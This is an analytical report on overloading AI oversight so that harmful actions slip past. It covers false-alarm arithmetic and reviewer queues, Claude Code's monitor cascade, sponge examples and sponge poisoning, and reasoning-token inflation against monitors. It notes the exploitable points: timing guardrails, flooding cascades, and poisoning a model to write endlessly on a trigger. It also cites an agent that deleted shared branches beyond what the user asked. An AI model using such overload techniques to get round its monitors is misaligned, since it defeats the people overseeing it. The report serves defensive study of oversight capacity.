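# Resource exhaustion as a way to weaken oversight of AI systems

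## What overseeing an AI system involves

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system receives, writes and does, and stopping or correcting it when something is wrong. This work has grown as AI agents have spread. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a command to run or an email to send. The result of the call is added to the conversation before the next step. An agent can run for hours, and no person reads everything it does.

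Monitors, reviewers and auditors divide the work of oversight. A monitor is an automated system, often itself a language model, that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. A monitor that can block an action before it takes effect is called a guardrail. A reviewer is a person who approves, rejects or investigates individual items. An auditor is a person or outside body that examines the records afterwards, usually a sample of them.

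All overseers have limited computing power, time or attention. Resource exhaustion is a familiar attack in computer security, in which the attacker gives a server more work than it can do so that it fails to respond to its ordinary users. Oversight may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An attacker, or an AI system with aims its developers did not intend, might use up the overseers' resources on purpose, so that they skip checks or do them badly and a harmful action goes through.

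### One action and its checks

Claude Code, a program in which a language model writes and runs code for its user, is a good example because its maker, Anthropic, has published how its checks fit together and how often they err. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from Anthropic's incident log in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent went further than the user meant and issued a command to delete branches on a shared server. It also explains the checks such a command goes through before it runs.

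Simple rules first allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. These rules take almost no compute. A command that deletes shared branches satisfies none of them, so it goes to a monitor, a language model that applies written criteria to the user's messages and the agent's commands. The monitor first produces a single token (a word or piece of a word) that amounts to "block" or "allow", under an instruction to block when in doubt. It reconsiders the case and reasons in writing only if that first answer is "block". If it still decides to block, the agent is told why and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. If no one is available, it ends the process.

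The written reasoning removes most false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full sequence blocked 0.4%. But the full sequence also let through 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. Those last two figures are based on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

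What does all this consume? For a monitor, mainly tokens. Pramod and colleagues write the cost as a sum over every point at which the monitor makes a check:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

Step-by-step reasoning makes a monitor write roughly ten to a hundred times as many tokens, so Claude Code's monitor uses it only for doubtful cases. A guardrail also adds seconds of delay, because the action has to wait for the verdict.

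Reviewing takes time and attention. Before the automatic monitor existed, Claude Code users had to approve each command, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people had stopped looking closely, though the figure alone cannot establish that, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Still, alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many uninformative alerts, has long been documented in other fields.

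An audit does not delay an AI system's work, because it reviews actions after they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such audit. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade each from 0 to 10, once for the severity of any harm and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An audit like this can improve the rules for future sessions, but it cannot recover data that has already been stolen.

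How much time a check has depends on the harm. In one synthetic transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent sets out at message 25 to trick employees into revealing their passwords by email, and at message 68 it sends the passwords to the attacker, so a flag at message 71 comes too late. Across their benchmark, the median gap between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the harm itself is ten messages when a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and two when the harmful instruction arrives inside something the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. A monitor that runs three messages behind would flag a typical prompt injection only after the harm was done.

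### Late checks and wrong checks

An attacker can therefore defeat a check by delaying it or by making it give the wrong answer. The usual terms for these attacks come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' or processes' timely and reliable access to a system's services. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. The definitions cover "predictive" AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, but they apply well enough to monitors, which classify actions as safe or unsafe.

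Claude Code's design includes a defence against an integrity attack. An agent could write a persuasive excuse for a dangerous command, for instance that the user had implicitly approved it, and the monitor might accept the excuse. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's prose from the monitor's input. An availability attack would target the monitor's time or budget instead of its judgement.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys attacks that make a neural network do more computation than an input of that kind should need. Many of these attacks leave the network's answer unchanged, often by design, so a defender who tracks only whether answers are correct may not notice them. The survey also counts guardrails among the resources that many users share, so a computation-heavy request from one account can delay the checks on a harmful request from another.

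When a check does not finish, the system must still either let the action through (fail open) or hold or refuse it (fail closed). If it fails open, the distinction between availability and integrity stops mattering, because the attacker gets the same result as if the monitor had wrongly judged the action safe, without having to fool it.

### Why rare harm produces so many alerts

Overseers can be short of capacity before anyone attacks them, because false alerts can take more time to review than they have. Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is true. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the day's alerts take about 834 hours, or about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days.

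The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase the true alerts from 9 to 10 and leave the 10,000 false ones unchanged.

| Harmless actions flagged | False alerts a day | Reviewers needed | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 104 | 0.09% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 42 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 8% |

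The base rate is how often the thing being looked for occurs, and the base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector without considering that rate. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusions in 2000. As *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) restates the argument, useful detection needs both a low false-alarm rate and a high catch rate, and researchers still don't clearly understand how low the false-alarm rate must be.

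A count from a working security centre fits the arithmetic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how maintainers suppress false alarms in detection rules, cites Yang and colleagues, who counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had an ordinary business explanation. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues use the same count in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), but point out that it comes from a single organisation. Alerts should still far outnumber true attacks wherever real attacks are rare.

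Operators set a monitor's sensitivity so that it raises no more false alarms than their staff can review. Pramod and colleagues build such a limit into their benchmark by allowing each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. This limit is generous, since an organisation with a million transcripts a day could face up to 100,000 false alerts a day. A monitor can therefore score well on the benchmark and still raise far too many false alarms for people to follow up.

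People at leading AI companies already review only a very small share of the transcripts that monitors flag. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 208 people working full time. AI agents often make a first pass over flagged cases, so a transcript that no person reads may still have been checked a second time.

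### Three ways to cause overload

Oversight capacity is the number of checks of a given quality that overseers can complete in a given time. Overseers become overloaded when checks come due faster than that. Someone trying to overload them can send more items, make each item harder to check, or wear down the overseers' attention.

The simplest method is to give reviewers more items to check. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes this method in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, describes adversaries who flood a system with junk so that analysts waste time on the extra detections, or who burden AI agents with low-severity events and approval requests that people must then work through. In the example above, a second million harmless actions would require another 104 reviewers, as would making the original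 million look suspicious enough to double the false-alarm rate. MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "Feasible", while many neighbouring entries are rated "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The rating is weak evidence that the technique hasn't been used, though, since deepfake-assisted phishing has the same rating and its entry lists real frauds.

An attacker can exhaust a system without sending many items by making each one take more work. Gu and colleagues contrast this with ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which rely on volume. A single well-formed request of normal size can trigger a disproportionate amount of computation while passing filters that count requests or measure their size. Similarly, a case might take a human reviewer ten minutes to understand instead of the usual five. If every alert were like that, 208 reviewers would be needed instead of 104.

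Poorer attention is harder to quantify. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls by 0.02 with each further review, to a minimum of 0.2. These values are assumptions, not measurements of people. The simulated reviewer can keep up with the queue while catching less and less, which a count of completed reviews would hide. The other two methods also lead to poorer attention if staffing stays fixed. For example, twenty reviewers who have to clear 10,000 alerts in an eight-hour day can give each one about 58 seconds.

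### The claim in five premises

For deliberate overload to get a harmful action past its overseers, five things have to be true.

1. Capacity is finite, and checking costs more than acting. If checks were cheap enough, a defender could simply buy more of them than any attacker could use up.
2. The party being checked can raise the load. That party may be a user, an outsider who plants text for an agent to read, or the model itself.
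3. Under overload, overseers skip or weaken checks while the actions go ahead. Ndichu and colleagues define two quantities that would reveal this in a security team: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift.
4. That party can get the harmful item among those skipped. This asks for more than a general backlog. If reviewers had time for only half of the alerts and chose them at random, a harmful action's chance of reaching a reviewer would drop from 90% to 45%, which is still a serious risk for anyone who cannot afford to be caught.
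5. Nobody notices and responds in time. Overload leaves traces, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each item.

A larger flood makes skipped checks more likely, but it is also easier to notice. If the oversight system holds every unchecked action, the attack only causes a delay. An attacker would therefore do best with a load that is large enough to degrade the checks but still looks like ordinary heavy use.

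## Why checking can cost more than acting

Overload works only if the overseers run out of capacity before the attacker runs out of things for them to check. That depends on how close the overseers already are to their limit and how much work it takes to check an item compared with producing it.

### Queues near their limit

The arrival rate is the number of items that reach a reviewer in an hour. The service rate is the number the reviewer could finish in an hour of uninterrupted work. Items that have arrived but are still unfinished make up the backlog. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from an item's arrival to the decision on it is

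W = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The queueing model has one reviewer, who takes items in the order they come. Items arrive at random and independently of one another, review times vary at random (many short, a few long), and nobody withdraws an item. The arrival rate must be lower than the review rate, and both must hold steady long enough for the queue to settle at its average.

A reviewer who needs five minutes per item can clear 12 an hour, which gives these results:

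| Arrivals an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 119 |
| 15 | 100% | no stable value | grows by 3 an hour |

When 15 items arrive each hour, at least 20% of them must go unreviewed for as long as that rate lasts, whatever order the reviewer takes them in.

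A small added load matters most near capacity. One more item an hour adds two minutes to the mean time when six are already arriving, and half an hour when ten are. The reviewer can catch up after a busy spell only in spare time, which is half of each hour at six arrivals an hour but only 30 seconds at 11.9. Slower reviews have the same effect as extra items. With 11 arrivals an hour, the mean time rises from one hour to nine if each review takes 5 minutes 24 seconds instead of 5 minutes.

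Real teams differ from the model. Several reviewers who share one queue have shorter delays than a single reviewer who is equally busy, because a slow item holds up only one of them. A queue with 11.9 arrivals an hour would also take months of continuous work to reach its ten-hour average, so a burst lasting one afternoon would cause much shorter delays.

Some overseers are so far past capacity that the formula no longer applies. At Anthropic, people read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that monitors flag. Nobody expects to finish the queue, so extra flags lower the chance that a person reads any given transcript. If the reviewers chose at random, doubling the flags would cut that chance to one in 4,000.

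### The cost ratio

The cost ratio is the resources an overseer spends per item divided by the resources the producer spends per item. *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?* (Robertson, 2026) gives an example from open-source software, where someone might draft a patch in five minutes with AI help and the reviewer then spends half an hour deciding what to test. The ratio in that case is 6. If the same patch had taken eight hours to write by hand, the ratio would have been about 0.06. The AI help raises the ratio almost a hundredfold, even though the reviewer spends the same half hour.

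A defender with far more resources than the attacker can withstand a high ratio. At a ratio of 6, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget can still check everything. However, the two sides often need different resources. The attacker can buy more computing within minutes, while the defender may need hours from the few people who understand the system, and training more of them takes months or years.

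AI can also make a check take more work. A human author usually understands a change before submitting it, so the reviewer checks reasoning that somebody has already done. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that the software usually discards a coding agent's reasoning once the code exists, and the reviewer has to work out what the change was for. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers showing that median review time rose by 441.5% as teams went from low to high AI use. Faros has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells products for the problem. The changes were also 51% larger on average, so lost reasoning explains only part of the increase.

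Large companies have the problem too. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average human-submitted code change at Meta roughly doubled in length in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines for others to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

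### Apache DataFusion's review queue

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, a component that other programs use to search and analyse data. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before it becomes part of the software. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes, from a maintainer's perspective, what happened when coding agents made pull requests easy to produce.

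The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Reviewing them would take six hours, at Robertson's figure of half an hour each.

Lamb had always reviewed newcomers' pull requests carefully, because writing one took real work and showed that the author cared about the project. A short prompt to an agent now produces a pull request that looks the same. Lamb's earlier *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports that review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, so each further round takes the maintainer's time and almost none of the contributor's. Lamb was taking weeks to get back to established contributors, and attributes this partly to a habit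 of starting too many things at once.

The flood also used up machine time. DataFusion shares its testing computers with other projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Tests used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn the wait was more than seven hours.

The maintainers responded with several new rules:

- Contributors who lack permission to change the code directly may have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
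- Fully autonomous agents may not contribute. A person has to supervise the work.
- Maintainers close pull requests from very prolific authors much sooner if the authors ignore review comments or paste in an agent's replies.
- Most tests on a contributor's change now run on the contributor's own allowance of computing time.

Lamb also reviews changes from DataFusion's users and past contributors first, and more often asks authors to rework a change before it goes in. One proposal began with more than 1,200 changed lines that were hard to verify, and the project accepted a version with 191. The work needed to check a change therefore depends partly on how much care its producer takes, so a producer could waste a reviewer's time by deliberately submitting careless work.

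Moving the tests brought the wait back down to minutes. The limit on pull requests has had less effect, and the number open was still rising on 1 December. Apache DataFusion's guide for contributors describes reviewers' time as the project's scarcest resource.

Lamb thinks most of the people involved meant well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may not realise how this affects the maintainers. The case is good evidence that easily produced work can overwhelm expert reviewers, since it happened without anyone trying. It is much weaker evidence that overload gets harmful work through, because a pull request that nobody reviews normally stays out of the software. The main harm was delay. However, Lamb says that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes on an agent's word alone, which would allow harmful changes through. A hostile contributor could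 also get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

Anthropic has run into the same shortage while trying to help. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it uses AI models to find security flaws, including in open-source software. By 2 November, its scans of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic and the firms had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 flaws. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast this work proceeds.

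*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, explains that the two counts measure different things. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck's 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. By Anthropic's figures, 88% of reported flaws remain open, and by VulnCheck's, 96% do.

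The totals also give rough arrival and service rates. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 23 weeks, those totals rose by about 150 reports and about 23 patches a week, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Limited capacity is one reason, but patches also take time to write and release, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing.

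The backlog also reflects the work of repairing confirmed flaws, not just the work of checking. AI had not made repairs easy by mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of the time to patch six serious flaws and found that few of the patches removed the whole problem without breaking something else. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

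The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, illustrates the work that checking alone requires. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without an outside firm's check, including to projects that ask for everything it finds. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 of the reports it received from Anthropic. The project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. Someone had to investigate the 19 before rejecting them. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public because of the volume it receives from all sources.

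Sorting by severity would help only if the ratings were reliable. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. When most of the queue is labeled urgent, the label is little help in deciding where to start. An attacker would have a reason to exaggerate severity, which Claude apparently did not.

Money and staff help companies fix flaws faster. Anthropic says that a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies were using paid engineers to repair their own products.

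Glasswing shows that even a well-funded organisation can produce findings much faster than it can get people to check them. It does not show an attack getting past a check because of overload. The flaws were in the software before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic gives priority to the findings it considers most serious, whereas someone trying to hide a dangerous item would want it at the back of the queue.

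### When AI makes checking cheap enough

AI can also read code, so it may reduce the effort of checking as well as writing. Osmani's open-source projects receive more pull requests in a day than Osmani could read carefully in an evening. Osmani therefore has a coding agent sort each batch into changes that look safe, need work or carry high risk. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and most of the time on the risky ones. The agent never makes the final decision. Osmani considers this arrangement the main reason the queue is still manageable.

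Meta goes further and lets software approve some changes with no human review. Adams and colleagues describe how its system first excludes sensitive code and sources without a suitable record. A statistical model then estimates the risk of each remaining change, and a language model reads the code. The system accepts a change automatically only if the language model places every part of it in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Other changes go to people. The system has reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into use. Compared with other changes, those the system reviewed were reversed a third as often and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

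This is strong evidence that AI can take over a large amount of routine checking, but weaker evidence that it checks as well as people do. The changes Meta sends to the system already look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. They also came from Meta's own engineers and tools, so no one had a reason to disguise a dangerous change as a routine one.

This kind of sorting could shorten the queue. Suppose 15 items an hour arrive for a reviewer who can clear 12. If an AI system correctly settles 60% of the arrivals, six an hour remain, and by the queue formula the mean time from arrival to completed review falls to 10 minutes. But the remaining items are likely to be the hard ones. If each takes ten minutes to review instead of five, the reviewer can clear only six an hour and again has no spare time to catch up.

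Automation therefore solves the problem when it can settle most items without a person, makes few serious mistakes on them, and leaves no more than reviewers have time to check. Keeping serious mistakes rare is harder if someone is choosing items to exploit the system's mistakes. AI reviewers can often tell whether a change contains a bug, but Lamb sees many AI-written changes that are technically correct and solve a problem nobody has. Even when an AI reviewer approves a change, a maintainer still has to decide whether the project should want it.

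When the monitor is fully automated, checking an action may already cost less than producing it. Claude Code's monitor usually reads an action and writes a single token, which should take less computation than the agent used to produce the action. A user who pays for the agent's work would then spend more on a flood of actions than the company spends on checking them. That expense offers no protection when someone else pays for the agent's tokens, as when an outsider plants text for another person's agent to read or a misaligned model runs on its developer's computers.

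## Sponge examples and the cost of running a model

An automated monitor may use much more time and energy on inputs chosen by an attacker than on ordinary inputs. Two inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) exploited that difference with an attack that uses sponge examples, which are inputs built to make a network use an unusually large amount of energy or time.

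### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

A neural network mostly multiplies activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, by weights fixed during training. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative activations into zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip it. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that 44% of a network's operations, on average, involve a zero. If an input produces fewer zeros, the chip can skip fewer operations.

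Müller and Quiring (2024) found in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* that flat, evenly coloured images leave image classifiers with fewer zero activations. The network's filters respond to patterns, and a flat image has none, so their outputs cluster near zero. The next step rescales these outputs and usually shifts them slightly upwards, which makes most of them positive, so ReLU doesn't set them to zero. In ResNet-18, a common classifier, 71% of activations were non-zero after ReLU for nearly uniform images, compared with 59% for ordinary photographs. The effect matters only on hardware that skips zeros, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) generally don't.

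Some networks can also stop early, returning an answer at the first of several exit points where their confidence is high enough. An attacker can alter an easy input so that confidence stays low and the network runs to the end. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which a small device ran the early layers and a remote server ran the rest. The attack sent at least 96% of inputs through to the server, and average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. When the attackers had full access to the network, the attack also made most of the answers wrong, so a defender who tracked accuracy would have noticed.

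The amount of computation a language model needs depends on the number of tokens it reads and writes. Rare or misspelt words take more tokens than common ones. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which common English vocabularies split into four tokens, or seven if one letter is mistyped as another. Output usually matters more than input, because the model writes one token at a time and each requires another pass through the network, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit.

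### The original experiments

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples in two ways. One method uses gradients inside the network and needs access to its weights. The other is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and alters the inputs that have taken the most time or energy to process so far. It can work from those measurements alone. They tested the results on a CPU, a GPU and a simulated chip that skips zeros.

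The table shows how much more energy and time sponge examples took on the GPU than natural text of the same length. The genetic algorithm had access to the models' internals in these tests.

| Task | Input size (characters) | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation, 2018 model | 15 | 31× | 26× |
| English–German translation, older model | 15 | 28× | 24× |
| English–Russian translation | 15 | 26× | 23× |
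| English–French translation | 15 | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 27× | 21× |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 2.1× | 1.3× |

The paper's headline figure, a roughly thirtyfold increase, fits three of the four translation models and is close for the pronoun task. It is far too high for the bottom two tasks, where the model only chooses a label. The pronoun task also ends in a choice and uses the same kind of model, but its increase is much larger. A plausible reason is that the software scores every phrase the pronoun might refer to, so an input with more candidates requires more computation.

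An input can increase a model's energy use without being optimised to do so. Random strings took more energy to process than natural text in all of these tests, from 6% more to 13.5 times as much.

Attackers did much worse when they could not measure the target. Sponge examples built against one translation model raised its energy use by a factor of 34 to 41, depending on the hardware. On three other translation models, the increase was only about two- to threefold.

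The researchers also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing anything about its internals. They kept every input to 50 characters and used the genetic algorithm to select inputs that produced slow replies. Response time rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds in each of four runs, and some translations were thousands of characters long. The small baseline makes the 6,000-fold increase sound more dramatic than it is, and Gu and colleagues warn about ratios of this kind in general. Six seconds is still a long delay for 50 characters of text. The experiments took around 200,000 paid queries, which a provider could notice.

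Images gave much weaker results. Sponge images raised energy use by 1% to 3% on the simulated chip, and the differences on a GPU were too small to measure reliably. According to Gu and colleagues, a later study also found increases of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

### Costs built in during training

An attacker who can influence a network's training can make it expensive to run on every input. Cinà and colleagues call this sponge poisoning. The attacker might be a contractor who trains the model, or one of several parties who train it together. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. On a small share of the training updates (5% or 15% in the experiments), the attacker adjusts them to reduce

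errors − λ × (number of non-zero activations)

where λ sets how much weight the extra cost gets. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, which a count does not, so the attacker replaces the count with the sum of a² / (a² + σ) over all activations a, where σ is a very small number. Each term is 0 when the activation is zero and close to 1 when it is clearly different from zero.

Cinà and colleagues poisoned two image networks on three image datasets. At the stronger settings, energy use on a simulated zero-skipping chip rose by 22% to 57%, while accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and sometimes improved. The attack cannot raise energy use much further because it only removes the savings from zero-skipping. In the worst case, poisoning raised energy use from 63% to 98% of what the network would use without zero-skipping. Further training with the sign of the penalty reversed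 can repair a poisoned network, but takes about as much computation as training a new one.

Pruning, which removes the less important weights or neurons from a trained network, is a remedy that takes fewer resources. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tried it on poisoned models that recognise a person's activity from a phone's motion sensors. Gu and colleagues report that it reduced the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times. Heavier pruning also lowered accuracy, especially when it removed whole neurons.

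Both energy figures are rough. Hasan and colleagues took their measurements on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, and some readings fell below the precision of the measuring tool. Such a card does not normally skip zeros, so having fewer zeros would not easily explain a fourfold increase.

Poisoning can do more damage to a model that writes text. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that altered less than 1% of the training data and taught a language model to write endlessly whenever a trigger appeared. The effect survived later safety training. Pruning would be a poor defence, since it reduces the computation per step without limiting the number of steps. An organisation that builds its monitor on a model from an untrusted source could inherit this problem, and inspecting the monitor's inputs might not reveal it.

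### Intermediate-work amplification

By September 2026, researchers had published dozens of attacks that exploit the fact that some inputs take more computation than others, on systems from self-driving cars to AI agents. Gu and colleagues find a common mechanism in most of them, which they call intermediate-work amplification. Some stage inside the system receives many more objects or tokens than an ordinary input of the same size would produce, and more than its designers planned for. The definition excludes floods of requests and inputs that are simply very long.

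Object detectors are the best-studied example. A detector first proposes boxes that might contain an object, and a later stage compares the boxes and discards duplicates. One attack raised the number of proposed boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and total processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The number of boxes grew 188-fold, but the whole system became only 2.7 times slower. The detector also missed 82% of the objects it had found before the attack.

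The work done in the overloaded stage does not always grow in proportion to the number of items it handles. Comparing every box with every other takes about four times as much work when the number of boxes doubles. When a model writes text, the work grows more nearly in proportion to the length, but attackers can still add a lot of it because they can make the output so much longer.

Published amplification figures may not apply to other systems. When another group retested four attacks on 15 object detectors, attacks tuned to one version or size of a detector failed on others. The detector's settings also limited how much extra work an attacker could cause, since one version could pass on 25,000 boxes and a later one only 8,000.

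### Which monitors are exposed

Most of this research concerns translation and images, so its relevance to oversight depends on how a monitor works. The table compares common monitor designs on inputs with the same number of tokens. A probe is a small classifier that uses little compute to read the internal activations of the model under oversight. A cascade is a chain of monitors in which one that uses little compute handles most items and passes the rest to one that uses more.

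| Monitor | Can an input's content change the cost of checking it? |
|---|---|
| Probe | Hardly |
| Classifier that returns a score | Hardly, on ordinary dense hardware |
| Language model that writes one token | Hardly, unless it routes tokens to different parts of the network |
| Language model that reasons in writing | Yes, up to its output limit |
| Cascade | Yes, by changing how many items reach the costlier monitor |
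| Agent that investigates with tools | Yes, by changing how many steps it takes |

A fixed-size classifier on ordinary hardware performs nearly the same multiplications whatever the text means. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) describe the computation in a dense network as "essentially input-independent". They instead attacked spiking networks, in which a neuron uses energy mainly when it fires, and raised the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times. Those networks run on special low-power chips, so the result is weak evidence about language-model monitors in a data centre.

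The grammar and sentence-comparison tests provide the closest evidence on text classifiers. Sponge examples roughly doubled energy use and increased time by about 30%, probably because they contained more tokens for the same number of characters. An operator who budgets by character or request would therefore underestimate the energy and time needed to process unusual text, while one who counts tokens would see most of the increase.

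An attacker has little room to lengthen the output of a language model that writes a single token, but the resources the model uses per token may still vary. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of several specialised sub-networks. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that sent all tokens to the same few experts. The devices holding those experts became a bottleneck while others sat idle, which roughly tripled the delay on one such model, Mixtral-8x7B.

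An attacker could exploit a cascade by making harmless items look doubtful. In the nearest experiment, which involved image recognition, a small model on a device sent difficult images to a larger one in the cloud. Slight changes to the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which more than doubled the larger model's work without any extra requests. Claude Code's monitor has more room for such an increase. Its quick check normally sends only 8.5% of harmless actions on to written reasoning, so that step would run almost twelve times as often if an attacker could make every action look doubtful. The rule that stops an agent after three refusals in a row would presumably not help, because an action that the reasoning step clears is not a refusal. No published test shows that anyone can do this to Claude Code.

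Monitors that write out their reasoning are the most similar to translation models. The same mechanism applies to them, but the thirtyfold figure does not, because the possible increase depends on how far a monitor's output limit exceeds its normal output. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had output limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. A monitor that normally writes 500 tokens and has a limit of 1,000 can at most double its output. One attack on guardrails, however, made them write 13 to 63 times as many tokens by trapping them in long reasoning.

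Longer output also raises the total cost by a smaller factor than the output grows, because a monitor has to read as well as write. Suppose it reads a transcript of 10,000 tokens and writes 500, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. If reading one token costs one unit, the check costs 10,000 + 5 × 500 = 12,500 units. If an attack makes the monitor write thirty times as much, the check costs 10,000 + 5 × 15,000 = 85,000 units, about seven times the original. Delay would grow by a larger factor than cost, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

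How much an attacker can achieve also depends on what they can measure. A guardrail delays the action it is checking, so a user can time it and gradually find inputs that slow it down, much as the researchers did with Azure. Outsiders can't time a monitor that reads transcripts later, so they would have to prepare their inputs on another model and hope that the effect transfers.

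## Reasoning-token inflation

Reasoning-token inflation means causing a reasoning model to write far more reasoning than its task needs. When a monitor reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, the computation for each check varies, because the length of the reasoning depends on what the monitor reads. Longer reasoning takes more computation, just as a longer translation does when a sponge example causes it. But the inflation is harder to notice than a short sentence translated into thousands of characters, because thousands of tokens of reasoning can be normal.

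### Why reasoning has no fixed length

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It tries an approach, checks it, and goes back if the check fails, with no fixed number of attempts. Every reasoning token adds to the computation a request requires, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReasoningBomb* that on hard tasks the reasoning tokens can far outnumber the answer tokens. Later tokens also take more computation than early ones, because the model refers back to all the earlier text to write each one.

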